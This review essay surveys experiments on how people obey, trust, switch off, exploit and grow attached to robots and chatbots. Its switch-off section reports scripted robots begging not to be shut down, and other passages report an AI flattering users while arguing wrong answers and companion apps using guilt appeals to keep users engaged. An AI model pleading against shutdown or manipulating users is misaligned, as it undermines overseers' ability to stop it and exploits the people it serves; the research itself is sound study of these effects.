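Unlike advice, an instruction may not give people any information. *Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014), written by two of the researchers involved, describes an experiment at the University of Manitoba in which participants renamed computer files for up to 80 minutes. The researchers had told them three times that they could leave whenever they liked. When someone tried to stop, the experimenter urged them to continue, starting with "Please continue. We need more data" and ending by saying that the experiment required it. The experimenter was either a man in a lab coat or a Nao, a robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice.

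The man kept 86% of participants working to the end, and the robot kept 46%. These percentages are consistent with groups as small as 14 and 13 people, in which case the true gap could be anything from under 10 percentage points to about 70. Participants argued with the robot and offered it compromises, which looks like social behaviour. Some said afterwards that they had continued even though they thought it might be broken.

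The same laboratory later ran a series of such experiments. In *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) report that about half of participants continued at a robot's direction after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body or of whether it seemed to act on its own, and they suggest that its perceived authority may matter more.

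Researchers in Poland have since repeated the file-renaming task with Pepper, a larger humanoid robot. Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) report in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* that 63% of participants obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed a person. A 12-point gap is hard to establish, because an experiment would need about 230 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. The difference in work was larger. According to the team's university, SWPS, participants renamed an average of 224 files under the robot and 355 under the person, and took an average of 82 seconds per file under the robot and 23 under the person. If everyone had slowed down that much, the number of files would have fallen by about 72%, but it fell by 37%, so a few very slow participants probably raised the average time.

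None of these participants had reason to think the robot knew something they didn't. But they knew that a university had put it in charge and wanted the data, so those who obeyed the robot may have really been obeying the researchers. A study could test this by showing the same four messages on an ordinary screen. If half of the participants still kept working, the robot's social cues would explain little. The lower rates for robots already count against the strong claim, although those rates are quite uncertain.

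### A robot in an emergency

People have also followed a robot just after watching it make mistakes. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues with 42 volunteers, most of them students. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each person to a meeting room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and circled there. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had entered through.

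*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* reports that all 26 participants in its main comparison followed the robot, although half had seen it perform poorly a few minutes earlier. The result is striking, but 13 people are too few to estimate precisely how often people would follow an unreliable robot. If one person in ten would refuse, about a quarter of groups that size would still contain nobody who refused.

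Robinette's team suggests that people saw the robot as an authority figure under time pressure, and that people overestimate what robots know. Both explanations fit the label on the robot's side and its lit-up arms, since people would normally assume that a building's emergency equipment works. The experiment didn't compare the robot with a human guide or an illuminated sign, so it can't show that people followed the robot because they treated it as a social actor. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

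The robots in all these experiments followed scripts or were controlled by a hidden operator. They could not explain a recommendation or answer an objection as a current chatbot can, so the experiments are historical evidence about simple machines.

### When the adviser is wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent experiments on how a machine's accuracy affects its influence. Students answered 30 difficult questions about physics, logic, probability and general facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, which argued for the answer the researchers had assigned it. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. The researchers used the fifth conversation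 to measure its influence.

The largest of these experiments had 420 students. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model argued for the wrong answer. Half the students had a conversation with the model, and the other half received a one-line hint from it. The table shows how often students gave up their correct answer.

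| Form of advice | Feedback after each question | After four right answers from the AI | After four wrong answers from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

When feedback told students the right answers, the AI's record of accuracy changed its success in conversation by 46 points. Without feedback, students mostly failed to detect how accurate the AI was, and its record made no reliable difference. Their reliance on the AI was high from the start and fell only when feedback exposed mistakes.

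In an earlier experiment in the series, students received no feedback and were unsure of their answers to the final questions. After four wrong answers, 89% of students switched to the AI's answer, compared with 90% after four right ones. Roughly 40% of students this unsure would have switched anyway, according to the researchers' method, but the AI still had a very large influence.

Conversations persuaded 42% of students in the larger experiment, while hints persuaded 17%. Social cues could explain part of that gap, since a conversation has more of them, but a conversation also includes reasons, which a hint does not. To separate the effects of cues and reasons, researchers could give a third group the same arguments as a page of text. The AI's record did not clearly matter more in conversation than with hints, which suggests that students were mainly learning how reliable the source was.

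Jones and colleagues found that flattery had the strongest association with successful persuasion of the strategies they examined, which suggests a social response. Flattery from AI can change how people judge their own conduct, so it might also make them accept other claims. But the researchers did not assign the flattery at random, so the AI may have flattered students who were already changing their minds.

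### When only the social cues change

If social response explains much of people's deference to AI, human-like cues should increase that deference when accuracy stays the same. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested this as part of a study of 348 people in Japan. Participants made predictions about strangers, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and could revise them after seeing advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Every adviser was right in exactly 70% of cases.

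In one part of the study, Tsuchiya and Baba compared 88 people who saw three advisers with a human-like presentation with people who saw three plain advisers. The human-like advisers seemed more useful in some tasks, but on average people did not conform to them more. The comparison had about a 90% chance of detecting a medium effect with all the tasks combined, but slightly below a 50% chance for any single task.

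Agreement among the advisers mattered much more. In the income task with three plain advisers, people who at first disagreed with the majority switched 84% of the time when the advisers were unanimous and 44% when one dissented. This resembles Asch's result, but agreement between advisers is also a sensible reason to think they are right. Participants reported little pressure, with average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6.

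Other experiments give mixed results. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* describes four experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni. In a trivia task, people who rated an AI as more human-like changed their answers to match it less often. When an AI voice advised people on moral questions, such as what to do about an undercharged restaurant bill, they liked the human-like version better but followed the robotic one more. In a simulated self-driving car, people did not consistently obey either version. The trivia result is weaker evidence than a comparison of two randomly assigned versions would be, because it compares people by their own ratings of the AI.

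*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite with simulated military decisions. People trusted the advice of the most human-like robot modestly more than that of the least human-like one, but a robot's physical presence made no difference compared with seeing it on a screen. *Trust Me on This One* reports more conformity to an assistant with a human voice than to one that used text. Zonca's participants likewise gave more weight to a supposed robot's estimates than to a supposed computer's.

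The effect of social cues may depend on how unsure people are. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a warm style nudged users to agree with a chatbot, particularly when the users had conflicting information. That fits a modest social effect, since people who can't tell which source is right have less reason to resist a friendly one. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues made a chatbot seem more human without making it seem more competent, so there is no reason to expect such changes to make people rely on it more for facts.

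### AI advisers and human advisers

People sometimes follow AI more than they follow people, which we would not expect if their reasons were purely social. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65%. The human advisers were other participants, who presumably argued less fluently than the AI, so the gap may reflect the quality of the arguments. A good record also helped the AI advisers more than it helped the human ones.

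Whether people follow a machine more than a human can depend on the task. Hedrih (2023) describes research in which people conformed more to an AI when counting objects, where only one answer was right, and more to a human when deciding what images meant. This pattern makes more sense if people considered which adviser was likely to be good at the task than if they followed whichever seemed more like a person. In that second case, the human should have had more influence in both tasks.

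A meta-analysis by Huang and Wang (2023) found no overall difference in persuasion between AI and human communicators. It counted perceptions, attitudes, intentions and behaviour as persuasion, so the average combines what people thought of a message with whether they acted on it. Zhou's pooled comparisons gave similar results for behavioural trust and taking advice. In both cases, machines and people may have equal influence without getting an equal social response. In the 1996 team experiment, for instance, calling a computer a teammate did not detectably increase the influence of its arguments.

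### Effort and automation bias

People may also follow a machine because checking it takes work. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, even when other information contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors: following wrong advice, and missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes people's preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. It also says people may think the system's judgement is better than their own.

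*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology paper, describes a stricter measure of automation bias that counts only cases where someone first judged correctly and then switched to the machine's wrong answer. It leaves out people who were already wrong because they may not have deferred to the machine. By this measure, the students who gave up their correct answers in Jones's experiment showed a great deal of automation bias.

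Other studies find much less compliance. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people at the US Military Academy followed wrong advice 9.0% of the time, and members of the general public did so 3.9% of the time. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Participants had a guide to match patterns against, so they could judge the advice independently, although in some conditions the guide was not enough to determine the answer.

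The effort of checking helps to explain such differences. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when verifying the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone. Motivation also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker bias or none. Because the studies used different tasks and samples, the count doesn't establish that expertise protects people, but it fits the idea that online workers often save themselves effort.

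People also differ in their habits. *The Decision to Verify* describes some users who trusted chatbots by default and rarely checked them, and others who remained sceptical whatever the circumstances. How much users relied on a chatbot depended on their prior trust in chatbots and how difficult they thought the question was for it, both of which are mainly expectations about accuracy.

### How much is left for social response

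No experiment measures how much each influence contributes to deference, but the influences can be roughly ranked by the size of their effects. For adults taking advice, the largest identified influence is how accurate they expect the advice to be. Feedback about an AI's record changed agreement by 46 points in Jones's experiment. Human-like presentation made no average difference in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment and had modest effects, in both directions, in other studies. Without feedback, people still seem to rely on expected accuracy, but their expectation comes from what they already believe about AI, and it persists partly because checking the advice takes effort.

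Authority explains more of people's compliance when a machine gives instructions than when it gives advice. An employee may follow an AI scheduler because the company has told staff to use it, whether or not its schedules are good. Experiments with robot supervisors suggest that staff may comply less, or work more slowly, than they would under a person, but they do not suggest that a friendlier robot would remove this difference.

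The remaining social effect in adults is probably small and most likely to appear when they are unsure. Children may be more susceptible, but the evidence for this comes mainly from one experiment with 43 children. An organisation worried about staff accepting wrong answers from an AI would therefore do better to provide quick feedback and make checking easier than to remove the AI's name and friendly tone.

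To measure the social effect properly, researchers would need to tell all participants how accurate an adviser is, give them feedback and vary only the adviser's human-like cues. If the cues raised the share of people who followed the advice from 50% to 55%, researchers would need about 1,560 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

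## Criticising, correcting and switching off machines

People who supervise an AI system sometimes have to reject its work, report its mistakes or shut it down. Research on social responses suggests that politeness and sympathy could make them lenient, as when a manager softens criticism of a likeable employee. But people also show less moral concern for machines than for one another, which could make them quicker to blame a machine, overrule it or take advantage of it.

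Both predictions could be true of the same person, who might feel bad about switching off a robot and still cheat it out of money. The second prediction also combines weaker moral concern with more blame, which need not go together. In Zhou's pooled comparisons, people shared less with machines than with humans but also held machines less responsible for what they did.

### Switching off a friendly robot

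In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues asked people to switch off a robot they had just played with. The robot, a 38-centimetre iCat with a movable face, helped each participant play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes. It gave some people good suggestions and others poor ones. In each group, it asked some people politely whether it could make a suggestion and insisted to others that it was its turn.

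The instructions had warned participants that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter told them by walkie-talkie to switch it off, the robot begged to stay on. They did this by turning a dial, which slowed the robot's speech until it stopped. Nobody pressed them further, and they could have left it on.

All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. Bartneck and colleagues excluded another 11, mostly because of a software error. The groups differed only in how long they took, which averaged 34.5 seconds when the robot was both intelligent and agreeable, 11.8 seconds when it was neither, and 15.3 and 17.7 seconds in the other two groups. Intelligence (p = 0.048) and agreeableness (p = 0.015) both had significant effects.

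The figure of 34.5 seconds comes from only eight people, whose times varied so much that the 95% interval runs from about 15 to 54 seconds. Bartneck and colleagues advise great care with the results. Turning the dial took only a second or two, and they take hesitation as a sign that the robot seemed alive. But they started timing at the experimenter's instruction, so the total includes any time people spent listening to the robot beg. Some participants may just have been curious about what a clever, polite robot would say next.

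### A robot that objects

The iCat begged in every condition, so the experiment couldn't show whether begging made a difference. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* with 85 people, nearly all students. Each spent about ten minutes with Nao, the small robot from the Manitoba obedience experiment, planning a week and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept strictly to the task with others.

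The experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that the data had to be saved, which might take some time, and that participants could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot then pleaded not to be switched off and said it was scared of the dark. Of the 43 people who heard this objection, 13 left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who didn't hear it. The difference is 28 percentage points (95% interval roughly 13 to 42). The robot's earlier manner had no reliable effect on whether people switched it off.

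Sympathy was the most common reason people gave. Of the 14 who left the robot on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they didn't want to act against its will. Three said that they had simply had the choice, and a few were curious about what would happen or afraid of doing something wrong. (Some gave more than one reason.)

The hesitation times suggest surprise rather than sympathy. Among people who switched the robot off after it objected, those who had used the task-focused robot took an average of 14.4 seconds, while those who had used the sociable one took 6.2. Without an objection, both groups took about 4 or 5 seconds. If sympathy caused the delay, people should have hesitated longer over the sociable robot, which they liked better. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that an emotional outburst from the task-focused robot conflicted with people's impression of it, so they needed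 time to make sense of what had happened. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the times leave out everyone who kept the robot on, and those people may have been the most sympathetic. But it weakens the case for using hesitation to measure how alive a robot seems.

Participants may also have been unsure what the experimenter wanted. When asked later whether the announcement had been a request or a free choice, they gave an average of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (request) to 5 (free choice). They had just heard that data needed saving, so some may have taken the objection as a warning that this was a bad moment to cut the power. Horstmann and colleagues accept that participants probably knew someone was observing them, and suggest comparing the robot with an ordinary device, which could be a laptop that displays a message asking users not to shut it down. If about 30% of people left the laptop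 on too, the robot's apparent fear would explain little.

A firm instruction may influence whether people switch off a robot more than the robot's objection does. Bartneck's participants were told to switch off a begging robot, and all of them did, whereas Horstmann's were only given permission. The robots and procedures differed in other ways, but two more experiments that Horstmann and colleagues describe fit this pattern. In one, based on Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, all participants followed instructions to give a robot the strongest electric shock, compared with 40% in Milgram's version with a human victim. In the other, everyone obeyed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer. People who destroyed a robot that seemed clever reported guilt and shame, so feeling bad about harming a machine doesn't necessarily stop people from doing it.

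In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) studied how people interpret a robot's shutdown. Forty students each sorted screws while an industrial robotic arm followed their movements as if interested, and then switched the arm off. For half of them the motors cut out at once, and for the other half the arm slowly folded up first. All the students described the shutdown as if the arm were a living thing. Most who saw the sudden version spoke as if it had died, while most who saw the slow one said it had gone to sleep. The study shows that a shutdown can be unpleasant to watch, but it did not measure whether anyone would refuse to switch a robot off.

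Oberlender and Erel also describe a 2024 study by Őrsi and colleagues, in which people with positive attitudes towards robots were more likely to comply when a robot asked to stay on. This suggests that Horstmann's result was not due to chance, although we can't tell from people's existing attitudes what caused them to comply. Oberlender and Erel don't identify any of the switch-off studies they discuss as a direct replication, and all of those studies used robots.

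A chatbot has no body that slumps when someone closes it, and users can usually reopen it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) examines how users react when companies shut down or change companion chatbots, but those users were losing a companion, not deciding as supervisors whether to stop a system. The robot experiments are therefore only indirect evidence of whether an office worker would delay stopping an AI agent that asked to finish its task. If a system must be easy to stop, the obvious precaution is to prevent it from making emotional appeals when someone tries to stop it.

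### Helping a chatbot that makes mistakes

Sympathy could also affect how people treat an AI system after it makes an error. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 244 people work with a chatbot to label 20 images, for example as a cat or an owl. The chatbot suggested a label, the participant chose one, and the screen showed the right answer. A round succeeded only if both were right. The chatbot was correct for the first 12 images and wrong for the last eight. Afterwards it apologised, explained its mistakes and promised to do better.

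The researchers varied whether the chatbot had a human-like identity, whether it expressed emotion and whether it used non-verbal cues such as emoticons. Each of these made participants offer it more emotional support. A human-like identity and emotional expression also increased their intention to give it practical help, and the researchers linked both effects to greater empathy. Each comparison had about 120 people per group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.36 standard deviations.

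These results support the weak claim, but they don't show that people became lenient. Someone can comfort a chatbot and still reject its next answer. Some participants may also have replied emotionally because the apology was emotional, not because they felt sorry for the chatbot. The experiment had no human partner who made the same mistakes, so it can't show whether people forgive a chatbot as readily as they forgive a colleague.

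Li and colleagues count correcting a chatbot's mistakes as a way of helping it, because corrections can improve its performance and what the person and chatbot produce together. A reviewer who feels sympathy for an AI system might therefore report more errors if they believe the reports will improve it, but fewer if the company uses error counts to decide whether to retire it.

### Exploiting cooperative machines

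The best evidence for the second prediction comes from games played for money. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with 1,975 people, who played once with either an anonymous human or an AI. In the Trust game, the first player can stop, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses either 70 points each or 100 points for themselves and none for the first player.

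The table shows how often people cooperated in the first four experiments, in the last one and in a later study in Japan.

| Game | Human partner | AI partner | Human partner, Japan | AI partner, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | – | – |
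| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | – | – |
| Reciprocity, final choice | 43% | 22% | – | – |

The clearest result is for the second player in the Trust game, where the gap is about 42 points (95% interval 27 to 56). Distrust can't explain this gap, because the second player already knows that the partner has cooperated. People in this role had also expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a human (83% and 79%).

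A wish to beat machines doesn't explain the pattern well either. In the Stag Hunt, a player who betrays a cooperative partner finishes ahead of the partner but earns fewer points than by cooperating. People cooperated with AI in this game almost as often as with humans, so they seem to have exploited the AI only when they could profit from it. In the Reciprocity game, where the partner had taken a risk purely for the participant's benefit, people who exploited an AI felt less guilty than those who exploited a human.

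The results for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken are weaker than they look because Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which check only for a difference in the predicted direction. Under the usual two-sided test, both p-values would be slightly above 0.05.

As in the studies of sharing, people may also have seen no harm in taking something that an AI can't use. The team partly addressed this in four further experiments by telling half of the participants that the AI earned money for the institution it represented. People still exploited the AI in the Trust game, though the evidence from Chicken was less clear. The researchers acknowledge that money for an unnamed institution may still matter less to people than money for a particular person.

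Bazazi and colleagues later found a similar tendency in the United Kingdom, where defections against AI were more often exploitative than defections against supposed humans. For *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues gave 600 people in Japan translated versions of the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. But these participants treated the two kinds of partner much more alike, as the table shows. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 among Americans.

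The Japanese study's claim that exploitation of AI is absent in Japan goes beyond its data. Second players in the Trust game still cooperated 10 points less with AI than with humans, and the researchers calculated that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed across both games. There is better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, at least for the Trust game. Guilt may explain this difference, but nobody varied it experimentally.

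Participants in all these games played only once and without conversation. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, most of them against a chatbot built on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. Participants cooperated with the chatbot in 49% of rounds when they couldn't talk to it and 84% when they could chat before each series of rounds. When participants could chat before every round, those playing the chatbot cooperated about 8 percentage points more than those playing a human, but the difference was only marginally significant.

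Conversation may therefore remove people's tendency to cooperate less with machines. Repeated play could also do this, because a player who exploits the chatbot in one round may do worse in the next as a result. Anwar and Georgalos had no human pairs who played without chatting, so they can't say how large the gap would have been without conversation. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) concludes that people often cooperate less with machines, but that AI doesn't consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation.

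When there was a chat before every round, participants' most common strategy against a human was to copy the partner's last move, which punishes any defection. Against the chatbot, it was to cooperate whatever happened. This could mean that people are slower to punish a machine, which would matter for supervision, but the chatbot rarely defected first, so participants had few chances to show how they would respond if it did.

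### Catching and reporting errors

Neither the switch-off experiments nor the games measured how well people review AI work. Li's participants could reject wrong labels, but the hypotheses were about the support they gave the chatbot, and the screen showed them each mistake anyway. Any conclusion from these studies about how a friendly tone, a name or a team label affects error reporting is therefore an inference.

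A measurement would have to separate noticing an error from being willing to report it. Suppose one reviewer flags 80% of an AI system's errors but also 20% of its correct answers, while another flags 60% of the errors and 8% of the correct answers. The first seems better at catching errors. Psychologists compare such reviewers with a measure of sensitivity:

sensitivity = z(share of errors flagged) − z(share of correct answers flagged)

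Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. The first reviewer scores 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.7, and the second scores 0.25 − (−1.41), also about 1.7. The two reviewers tell right answers from wrong ones equally well, but the second needs more convincing before objecting.

If a friendly tone makes reviewers lenient, they should flag fewer answers, both correct and incorrect, but still tell the two apart as well as before. If it makes them check less carefully, they should become worse at telling them apart. An organisation could address leniency by having reviewers send their reports to someone other than the AI. That would achieve little if the problem were less careful checking, and the organisation would need to make checking easier, as with automation bias.

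The existing evidence suggests that politeness alone would make a reviewer only slightly more lenient. People's ratings of a machine rose only slightly, if at all, when the machine itself asked for them, and a reviewer has more reason to be frank than a student rating a tutorial. Team labels showed no effect in 1996, so there is little reason to expect much from them either.

However, the games don't show that supervisors will be strict. Players earn more money by exploiting an AI, but a reviewer who corrects one usually gets only extra work. Someone who cares little about the machine has no reason to spare its feelings, but may not bother to correct it either.

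## Attachment to machines

Most of the experiments described so far lasted less than an hour, which is too short to show whether people grow attached to a machine. Researchers also use "attachment" for several different responses, and evidence of one may not be evidence of another.

| Response | Example | Study that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Liking after one conversation | Someone rates a chatbot as pleasant | A short experiment that randomly assigns people to different chatbots or partners |
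| Felt closeness | Someone feels connected to a chatbot or understood by it | Repeated ratings over weeks, ideally with a group that talks to a person |
| Habitual use | Someone opens an app every day | Records of use after a study stops requiring it, compared with another pastime |
| Distress at a loss | Someone grieves when a company changes or withdraws a chatbot | Measurements before and after the change, compared with users whose chatbot stayed the same |

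Frequent use and emotional closeness can occur separately. Someone may play a word game every morning without feeling close to it, or feel close to a friend they rarely see. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *She's Like a Person but Better*, cite research in which Replika users still valued the relationship after they began talking to the chatbot less. Frequent use can also have causes other than affection. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six companion apps. In five of them, the chatbot responded to users' goodbyes with guilt appeals or similar tactics, which increased engagement.

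### Closeness after one conversation

A single conversation can produce some closeness, and the chatbot's manner affects how much. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports two experiments by Alessia Telari and colleagues in Italy. In one, 163 people chatted for eight minutes with a chatbot that was warm, strictly factual or left on its default setting. Those who had the warm version felt closer to the chatbot than the other two groups did. In the other, with 158 people, deep questions increased closeness only indirectly, by leading people to reveal more, which gave the chatbot more chances to reply supportively. These results support the weak claim, but neither experiment compared the chatbot with a human partner.

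*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) compared human partners with a language model. Its two preregistered experiments, with 492 German students in total, used a procedure in which strangers become closer by answering the same series of questions. Participants typed an answer to each question and then read their partner's. They believed the exchange was live, but the researchers had collected the partners' answers beforehand. Some came from six students and the rest from PaLM 2, a Google language model that wrote as six fictional students. Afterwards, participants rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, where more overlap meant greater closeness.

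In the first experiment, all participants believed their partner was human. After emotional questions, such as one about their most treasured memory, they felt closer to the AI's characters than to the real students (4.48 against 3.85, d ≈ 0.36). After small talk they felt closer to the real students (4.33 against 3.82), but this difference was not significant, and there was no overall difference between the AI and the students. The AI's answers to the emotional questions contained more words about the self, feelings and relationships. Kleinert and colleagues think this disclosure made participants feel closer, as it does between people.

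However, the human side of this comparison was weak, because it consisted of six students whom the researchers had asked to answer each question within 90 seconds. Neither the students nor the AI could refer to anything the participant had written, so they couldn't give the supportive replies that mattered most in Telari's experiments. The result shows that a language model can write more intimate answers than a few students working quickly, but not that it would be better company in a real conversation.

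The second experiment used only the emotional questions and varied whether participants believed they were dealing with a person or AI. Those who believed it was a person reported an average closeness of 4.17, compared with 3.72 for those who believed it was AI (a d of about 0.25). Those who believed it was AI also wrote less, about 182 words compared with 198.

The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The published averages imply that the AI's answers had an advantage of 0.63 points when labelled as human and almost none when labelled as AI. But the label's effect on this advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.155), so the evidence for "only" is weak.

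The label also seems to have affected how close people felt at the start more than how much closer they grew during the conversation. Closeness rose by about 1.2 points with supposed humans and 1.0 with supposed AI. More than half of the final gap of 0.45 therefore existed before the emotional questions began, when participants had read only the partner's name, age, home and field of study.

### What an AI label changes

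Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, found a similar effect in nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation and received an AI-written reply that the researchers attributed to either a person or an AI. People rated the supposedly human replies as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. They gave lower ratings if they suspected that the person had used AI to help write the reply. The gap came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, rather than from those that showed understanding.

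*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) repeated one of these studies as a student class project, using a different AI model. The analysis included 272 people, compared with 725 in the original. The supposedly human replies again received higher ratings for empathy, with a d of 0.47 compared with 0.34 in the original. The new estimate is imprecise (95% interval about 0.2 to 0.7), so it gives no reason to think the effect has grown. Zhao excluded 76 of the 348 people recruited, mostly for failing an attention check, but the remaining sample still had about an 80% chance of detecting the original effect.

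As in the mock job interviews, a difference that depends only on the label is evidence against the strong claim. But the effect is fairly small. In Zhao's replication, both groups rated the replies above 8 out of 10 for empathy, so people who know that a reply comes from AI can evidently still find it kind. The experiments can't show whether these people feel that someone cares about them or are moved by well-chosen words, as they might be by a song.

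People's choices suggest that they care whether a human or a machine responds to them. Rubin's participants consistently chose a human when they wanted emotional engagement. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of such research, describes the same preference even in some cases where people rated the AI's replies as more empathic or had to wait for a human reply.

An AI label can also help. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies with 3,341 employed Americans on support after minor unpleasant experiences, such as a rude remark. People feared judgement less when they believed the support came from AI, and the researchers linked this to greater well-being. AI also exceeded people's expectations of empathy by more than human supporters did. This is compatible with Rubin's results, because people expect little empathy from a machine, so it can exceed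 their expectations and still seem less empathic than a person. The outcomes were all self-reported, and they were measured immediately, so they don't show whether the advantage lasts. But the lower fear of judgement counts against the strong claim, as does people's greater honesty with a computer than with an interviewer.

### Liking and attachment over several weeks

Heyselaar cites a three-week decline in a chatbot's ratings as a sign of novelty wearing off. That finding comes from a 2021 study by Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis, which had no control group and used a chatbot that predated ChatGPT.

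*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the newer trials. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a modern language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the trial. The researchers directly altered the model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. A separate group of 1,506 people had just one conversation.

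At first, participants found the warm, relationship-seeking versions of the AI 11 points more engaging, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the cold, relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points, because they had come to find the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more so. Warmth made no difference to how helpful they found the AI. They found moderately warm versions more appealing than colder or warmer ones.

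Attachment did not fade in the same way. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when conversations ended, which the researchers call separation distress. It averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. Across all versions, it rose by about 1.9 points a week, while the feeling that the AI understood them fell by 1.7. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" rising without "liking", a pattern psychologists also find in addiction.

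This interpretation goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Distress rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and it rose with the cold versions too. Some people may have been sorry to end a month-long routine. Distress did rise faster with warmer versions, but that result was barely significant (p = 0.045). The average difference of 6 points is much better established, and it supports the weak claim. Novelty explains the fall in liking well, but it does not explain the rise in distress.

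### Loneliness, dependence and habit

Trials give little sign that talking to a chatbot regularly makes people less lonely, as it should if chatbots met the same needs as friends. Kirk's participants had no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health after four weeks. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to talk to Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. With about 90 people per group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

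Participants who wanted more social contact at the start tended to see Replika as more human-like, and those who saw it that way reported a larger impact, whether good or bad, on their relationships with other people. This correlation doesn't show that seeing Replika as human-like caused the impact.

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting another new student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Sam improved students' mood more than the journal did and expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were less likely to respond to it with empathy. To explain why only texting a person reduced loneliness, Ruo-Ning Li, who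 led the study, suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. Another possible reason is that a fellow student can become a friend on campus.

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a larger trial without a human comparison (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people enrolled, only 981 completed the study, so the results describe people willing to keep up a daily routine for a month. Participants ended up slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Because everyone used a chatbot, the holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

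People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the study, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial scores. The link with dependence was modest, at about 0.1 points on a scale from 1 to 5 for each standard deviation of extra daily time. Participants chose how much extra time to spend, so those who were having a bad month may have turned to the chatbot more.

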